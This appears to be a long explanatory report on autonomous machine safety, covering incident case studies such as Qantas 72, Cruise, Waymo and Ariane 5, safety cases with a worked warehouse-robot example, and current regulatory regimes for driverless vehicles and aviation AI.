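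The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that served as switches, pushing in when the drone reached the ground. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reports that engineers dropped these switches from the MK30. Amazon called the reporting misleading, but its spokeswoman said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, so the removal seems well established.

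It is less certain whether the switches would have saved the drones. One unnamed person in the Bloomberg story said the MK27 registered a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed. If so, two switches would have overridden one false lidar reading, and the propellers would have kept turning. The NTSB's probable cause does not mention the switches, and Amazon disputes that they would have prevented the crashes.

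The sources also disagree about the weather. Bloomberg wrote that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and that light rain was falling. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The lidar reading was false either way, so the argument for a second kind of sensor does not depend on rain. Amazon has since told Bloomberg that it uses several sensor inputs so that a single bad lidar reading can't cause an accident.

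### Protection that acted on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) attributes the drop to the aircraft's envelope protection.

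An Airbus A330 has three units that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, which the flight computers need to detect an approaching stall. On one flight, one unit began to send false spikes while the other two worked normally throughout. The computers usually took the average of the first two units and used the third as a check. If one of the first two suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.

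This worked for a single spike. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers included it in the average. Simulations described by the ATSB reproduced the dive by averaging a false reading of 50.6 degrees with a true one of 2.3, which gives about 26. Two protections responded as if the aircraft were about to stall, and together moved the elevators by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls could not affect the pitch.

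The following year, an Airbus over the Atlantic lost its stall protection because its computers rejected the speed data, whereas on the Qantas flight the protection stayed on despite bad data. Making the computers quicker to reject doubtful readings reduces the risk of a false dive but leaves pilots without protection more often.

Airbus reviewed, simulated and tested the design in 1991 and 1992 without finding the flaw. The dive was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Certification rules allow up to 10⁻⁷ per hour for a failure of this severity, and the ATSB judged the flaw to be within the permitted range. However, with only one event, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence, so the record is consistent with the limit but does not confirm that the design met it.

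The result could have been worse if the protections had worked the same way near the ground. Below 500 feet, however, the main one acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers rejected any unit that had sent false readings for one second. The other protection worked only at high speed.

The Phoenix Wings Orca, a small delivery drone, had no such limit on its "disarm" control, which protects people from spinning propellers on the ground by switching off the motors. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, found that a second pilot's controller was still set to "disarm" after take-off. When the drone flew within range of that controller, a software bug let the signal through. The command cut power to the motors and disabled the emergency parachute, and the drone fell 60 metres.

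### When pulling over or stopping causes harm

Driverless cars seem to have a simpler way to stay safe, because they can stop. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which also hit her and then stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries.

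Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another one. In this case, the safety of pulling over depended on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit and where. Exponent, an engineering firm General Motors hired to analyse the crash, found that the software got the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her and the car's own position wrong, according to Carrier Management (2024). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. In a passage that NHTSA quotes, Cruise accepts that a car might try to pull over when it should stay where it is.

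At first, Cruise also failed to tell some regulators about the dragging, and said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit later that month.

A rule that the car must stay put after any contact with a person would have prevented the dragging. But stopped cars caused problems on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Some of Waymo's taxis stopped at or in junctions with their hazard lights on and blocked streets, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

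Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked for help at once that the staff fell behind. For example, staff who can answer ten requests a minute would keep up with five a minute, but if 20 arrived each minute for an hour, 600 cars would be waiting at the end of it, and the last would wait another hour.

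Hundreds of taxis stopped in the same hour can delay fire engines when the fire service may be busier than usual, even though one stopped taxi is usually just a nuisance. An engineer who assesses the safe state one car at a time will miss this, because the outage affected the traffic lights, the traffic and the demand for remote staff at the same time.

### A flight path the software had never flown

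On its first launch, flight 501, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its makers had reused the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and motion, from Ariane 4. The system had performed well on Ariane 4, and the inquiry board found in its July 1996 report that the makers had seen little reason to change software that worked.

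The failure began in a function that served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. It aligned the system before launch, and engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that Ariane 4 crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. The function converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The number never got that high on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast, and the conversion failed.

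Engineers had known that seven variables could cause such an error. To save computing time, they protected only four, judging that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That judgment was correct for Ariane 4's flight path. The specification for the reused system did not include Ariane 5's flight path, so nobody checked the system against it.

The rocket carried a backup unit with identical hardware and software. The backup failed first, and the active unit failed about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that it began to break apart and destroyed itself.

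More Ariane 4 launches would not have exposed the fault, because Ariane 5 changed one variable in the operating domain, horizontal speed, and the Ariane 4 record contained no evidence about its new values. Simulating Ariane 5's flight path with the real inertial reference unit would have exposed the fault, but the developers had decided to leave the unit out of those simulations.

### Good crash statistics and a broken traffic rule

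US drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past. When Waymo announced a recall that December, it said its cars had twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That average may well be right, but it is weak evidence of how the cars handle stopped school buses, because these encounters make up a tiny share of all driving.

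Waymo explains the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA. Its software had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no known problem of this kind until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, which predicted what other road users would do. Because of that change, the software sometimes classified a waiting taxi as blocking the bus, and the taxi drove on.

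The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. By the 3/*p* rule, even two dozen passes without a collision would show only that fewer than about one in eight passes ends in a collision, which is weak evidence of safety where children are crossing.

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize staying stopped for school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November, some perhaps in cars that had not yet received the update. NHTSA's Tanya Topka had already asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

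The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped correctly and sent remote staff a question about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Here a person gave the car wrong information, whereas the November update dealt with a conflict between two driving rules.

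Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo may be right that its cars do better than people around school buses. But the law requires every driver to stop, however badly others behave. A company can correct a fault across its whole fleet, which nobody can do with human drivers.

The investigations are still open. Talk1370 reports that the NTSB added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its inquiry. In November 2026 NHTSA began a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

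The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though NHTSA says most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and NHTSA had much longer to collect incidents afterwards. If there had been ten incidents in those two months and 20 in the next eight, two-thirds would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had halved. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the rate, but they can conclude that the update did not end the problem.

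### Why one accident can refute a guarantee but not give a rate

A single accident can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. Flight 72 showed that Airbus's protection could push the nose down when there was no danger of a stall, and 28 million hours of normal flight do not change that finding. Engineers can also use an explanation as specific as the 1.2-second gap to repair a design and look for similar flaws elsewhere, which they cannot do with a crash rate.

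Investigators have weaker evidence for claims about what would have prevented an accident, because they often have to rely on the manufacturer's simulator, as in the Volvo tests.

Accidents are poor evidence of how often a safeguard fails. Suppose a monitor faces 1,000 hazards and resolves 990 of them, and the other ten end in accidents. Investigators examine those ten cases and find that the monitor failed in every one. If it had resolved only half the hazards, they would have 500 cases to examine and would again find that it failed in every one. Someone who read only the accident reports could easily conclude that safety monitors are useless.

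Prevented accidents seldom get the same attention. The unit that failed on flight 72 had produced similar spikes in the same aircraft in September 2006, but the aircraft did not pitch down. In November 2025 an Amazon drone cut an internet cable in Texas and made a safe emergency landing. According to FLYING, the NTSB classed this as a "non-action event" and left it to the aviation regulator, although it was investigating two Amazon drones that had hit a crane the month before. The safe landing is better evidence than the crane collisions about whether the drone's emergency procedure works.

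Investigators may learn of incidents without injuries only by luck. When NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo and school buses in October 2025, it listed one incident, which it had found in a media report.

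## Safety cases, standards and approval by regulators

Before a company deploys an autonomous machine, someone has to decide whether its safety limits, proofs, test results and operating record are enough, taken together. In many industries, the company argues that they are in a safety case. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Regulators are now adopting the method for driverless cars, partly because nobody has found a test that would settle whether the cars are safe enough.

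### A safety case for the warehouse robot

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this robot is acceptably safe to carry goods in this warehouse". That is too vague for evidence to confirm or refute, so the author keeps breaking it into sub-claims until each is specific enough to check. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, use "argument" to mean the reasoning that links evidence to a claim. An assumption is a claim asserted without justification.

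A safety case can build its argument from five kinds of step. Concretion makes a claim precise, so that "acceptably safe" might become "hits a worker less than once in a million hours". Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and calculation or proof derives one claim from others. Evidence incorporation supports a claim with a test result or a record. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, as when a tester checks a scanner with a dummy instead of a worker. Each step also needs a side claim to justify it. For the dummy test, the side claim is that the scanner detects dummies and workers equally well.

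In the invented case below, the robot slows to 1 metre per second when its scanner detects anyone within 6 metres, and stops if the person comes within 2.5 metres.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The speed cap and automatic stop work | Constraint: a separate safety controller enforces them and fails at most once in 10 million hours | Nobody changes the scanner's settings |
| If braking starts at 2.5 m, the robot stops before the worker reaches it | Proof from the equations of motion | The robot can brake at 1 m/s² |
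| The scanner misses at most one person in 1,000 | Test: 3,000 runs at a dummy without a miss | The scanner detects workers as well as it detects dummies |
| Workers step into a robot's path 500 times per million hours | Field record: 1,000 times in 2 million hours | The work in the aisles stays the same |

The proof adds three distances. The robot travels 0.1 metres while it reacts and another 0.5 metres while it brakes. Reacting and braking together take 1.1 seconds, in which a worker walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres. The total is 2.36 metres, just within the 2.5 metres available.

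The author can then calculate the collision rate. If workers step into a robot's path 500 times per million hours and the scanner misses one in 1,000, the robots hit 0.5 workers per million hours. Failures of the safety controller add at most 0.1, even if every one ends in a collision. The total of 0.6 is below the limit of one. Two million hours without an injury would by themselves support only a limit of 1.5 injuries per million hours. The case's stronger conclusion therefore depends on the assumptions in the right-hand column.

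If dust halves the robot's braking, a robot that starts to brake 2.5 metres from an approaching worker will still be moving at about half a metre per second when they meet. The proof then no longer supports its sub-claim. Without that support, the calculation puts no useful limit on collisions, because in the worst case all 500 encounters could end in one.

A defeater is a reason an argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that the same model hit someone in another warehouse. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the testers used only dummies standing on the floor, the tests don't cover a worker who leans out from a shelf above the scanner's beam. If 1% of encounters are like this and the scanner misses all of them, the robots will hit five workers per million hours, however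 well the 3,000 test runs went. The author could add a higher scanner, ban picking from the shelves while robots are running, or weaken the top claim. The new scanner or the ban would need its own evidence.

There is no agreed way to express confidence in a whole safety case as a number. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of four sub-claims, adding the four 5% doubts gives at least 80% confidence that all four are true. With 20 sub-claims, the doubts add up to 100%, so this method guarantees no minimum level of confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence as a research topic. In many situations, they expect assessors to judge whether the remaining defeaters are significant.

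### Standards for writing the case

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers safety cases for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that a safety case has to address, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for a vehicle's driving.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the machine is in use. For the warehouse robot, one indicator might be the share of people the scanner misses, which staff could measure by reviewing video. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of three or more misses in 500 encounters is about 1.4%. A site manager who found three should treat the claim as probably false, even if nobody had been hurt.

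Two guides from the University of York describe how to assemble the evidence. AMLAS (2021) covers machine-learning components in six stages: the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. If the robot used a neural network to recognise people in camera images, its developers would have to turn "don't hit anyone" into a required detection rate at a stated distance, show that the training pictures included crouching and half-hidden workers, and test the network on pictures not used in training. SACE (2022) covers the whole machine and its surroundings, including what the machine does when it leaves its operating domain, for instance by rolling from a dry aisle onto a wet loading dock.

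Carmakers work with several overlapping standards. According to Salako and Muhammad, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. Uber's software, which was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, is an example of the kind of problem ISO 21448 covers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards for AI and gives guidance on arguing that an AI component is safe. None of these standards specifies how many pictures of half-hidden pedestrians are enough, so two competent teams could follow the same one and reach different answers.

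### How Waymo approves a release

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's approach to safety cases. The company's top claim is that its cars present no unreasonable risk. It sorts hazards into three layers: the vehicle and its hardware, the driving behaviour, and the operation of the service, such as remote assistance and maintenance. It also assesses the credibility of the case by checking the reasoning and the quality of the evidence.

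Another Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), sets out criteria for approving a new software release, including predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The papers omit the numerical thresholds and the full safety case, so outsiders can judge the method but not whether a particular release passed comfortably, narrowly or by an exception. The August 2025 release that led taxis to drive past stopped school buses presumably went through a similar review.

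### Evidence against the case

Leveson has long criticised safety cases because an engineer whose job is to argue that a machine is safe has a reason to collect evidence that it is. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, probably after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed recently, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it was full of errors and left about 40% of the hazards "open". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record had made people less careful about checking the design.

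Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). People writing a safety case have to search actively for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they answered each one. Sometimes they do this by writing a counter-case for the opposite conclusion. The reasoning should be deductive wherever possible, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can identify the claim they dispute. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies the method, adds that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

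*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from published cases so that later authors can check for similar ones. It quotes Rushby and colleagues, who write that a systematic search for defeaters "may be an effective way" to probe a case and counteract confirmation bias. Their caution seems right, because an author can list many easy objections and still miss the one that matters, and a list drawn from earlier cases is least useful for a new kind of machine.

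Independent review is the other common answer, but it can fail. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not done the job properly. Reviewers are more likely to find serious problems if they can see the raw test data, run their own tests and refuse approval without losing a customer. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supports safety cases for driverless cars but warns that without independent assessment they could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

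### What companies must show before and after release

Regulators differ in how much they check before release and how much they leave until a machine is in use.

| Rules | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EASA and FAA) | The agency certifies the design | Incident reports and mandatory repairs |
| UN rules for driverless cars | Safety case, audited safety management and credible tests | Continuous monitoring, incident reports and recorded data |
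| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The government authorises the vehicle | Continuing checks, incident investigations and power to suspend |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer assesses the machine, or an outside body does if certain learned systems perform safety functions | Market inspections and stored data on safety decisions |
| US federal rules for cars | The manufacturer certifies compliance with standards that do not cover automated driving | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |

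### Learned software in aircraft

Aviation agencies require failure rates too low for any feasible amount of testing to demonstrate, so built-in limits are especially attractive to them. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and later broadened, describes how to use runtime assurance to provide such limits. A developer can then concentrate the strictest checks on the monitor, the switch and the backup.

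In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, NASA researchers use a theorem prover to show that an aircraft with this kind of design stays safe even if its main controller is a black box. The proof assumes that the backup is trustworthy and that the monitor checks often enough. For example, a drone flying at 20 metres per second towards a forbidden area travels 10 metres between checks half a second apart. If the backup needs 30 metres to turn the drone around, the line that triggers the switch to the backup must be at least 40 metres from the boundary. With ten checks a second, 32 metres is enough.

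This works well for a boundary on a map but is much harder to apply when the monitor has to recognise something, such as a person on a landing pad. Agencies therefore also need a way to approve learned software directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed guidance it calls "learning assurance", which covers the choice of training data, the training process and checks on the finished model. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 that distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. Fixed software is easier to approve because the agency can examine the same version that will fly. Both agencies plan to begin with lower-risk uses and expand as they gain experience.

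### The UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require a company to have an audited safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, the company must define the operating domain, including roads, weather and light, and submit a safety case. Authorities can then audit the safety case or ask for more tests. The company must also show that its simulators are credible, which partly addresses the problem of simulated miles that leave out hazards such as black ice.

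The draft contains few numbers. One requirement for an automated driving system (ADS) is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". This is similar to the goal of Mobileye's following-distance model, but the draft gives no braking figures or formula. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained at a session in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

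Vague wording in the rules leaves much for regulators to decide. At a meeting in May, an expert proposed counting animals as road users, and others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a guide, due for submission in September, that is intended to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules also require a car to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. Consumer Reports objects that this comparison needs objective criteria. Waymo has made comparisons with average drivers on the road and with a simulated attentive driver, but neither fully provides such criteria.

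After release, the company must monitor its cars, report serious incidents and keep safety data that investigators can retrieve.

The UN rules have different legal effects in different countries. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), members of a 1958 agreement, which include the EU, Japan and Britain, will accept vehicles approved by one another without further controls. The United States, China and Canada adopted the rules under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but an official of the UN working group told AFP they would take effect in January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, under which a new regulation normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the agreement's members.

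### British and European law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. A company has to take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, which would cover conduct like Cruise's after its 2023 crash. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services available earlier.

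The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers the warehouse robot. Manufacturers can assess most machines' conformity with the regulation themselves, but an outside body must assess a machine-learning system that has "self-evolving behaviour" and performs a safety function. A company can therefore avoid outside assessment if it lets a neural network choose the robot's route but uses a conventional laser scanner to stop it, which gives the company a reason to keep the safety function simple. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the requirement covers networks that stop learning before the machine goes on sale.

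The regulation also requires the control system of a self-evolving machine to prevent it from acting outside its defined task and movement space, however well it has performed in tests. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data about such software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. An investigator could then check whether the scanner detected a worker before a collision.

### Self-certification in the United States

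The UN rules do not automatically change US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement considers whether to adopt such rules and notifies the UN forum if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. No federal standard covers how an automated system drives, though some states, including California, require permits. A company can apply for an exemption to leave out required equipment, as Amazon's Zoox did for its robotaxi. In September 2026, Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin after Tesla put them on the road without going through the exemption process.

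Safety cases fit awkwardly into this system because federal law requires standards to use objective terms. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026, would require companies to write safety cases. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that its requirements include words such as "sufficient" and "appropriately", on which reasonable people may disagree. The Trucker reports that companies would show the case to the government "upon request". If a regulator reads the case only after a crash, most of its benefit is lost. Todd Spencer, who heads an association of independent truck drivers, objected that the bill would let driverless 80,000-pound trucks operate on companies' unverified claims.

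A separate transport bill would apply a similar approach to heavy vehicles, but not to most robotaxis. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that manufacturers would certify their own compliance with a new standard built around a safety case. A House committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Marc Scribner of the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, defends the approach in Reason (2026), arguing that nobody yet agrees on a suitable performance standard or how to test it.

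NHTSA nevertheless wants objective tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. The agency intends to identify and measure skills that a driverless car needs, and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The rulemaking effort followed incidents with school buses and emergency crews, and a recall of thousands of Waymo vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed.

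Testing every release with a stopped school bus might well have caught Waymo's fault. A safety case could have missed it, because the engineers had changed a different part of the software. But a company can tune its cars to pass a published test, and a pass would show little about situations the test doesn't cover. The two methods would work better together, with fixed tests for known dangers and a safety case in which the company explains why those tests are enough.

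For now, the federal government learns about driverless cars mainly after they are released. In 2026 NHTSA sought to extend its crash-reporting programme for three years with streamlined requirements. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the miles driven in automated mode, whether the car had left its operating domain and whether remote staff were involved. NHTSA could then also check whether cars had stayed within the limits in a company's safety case.
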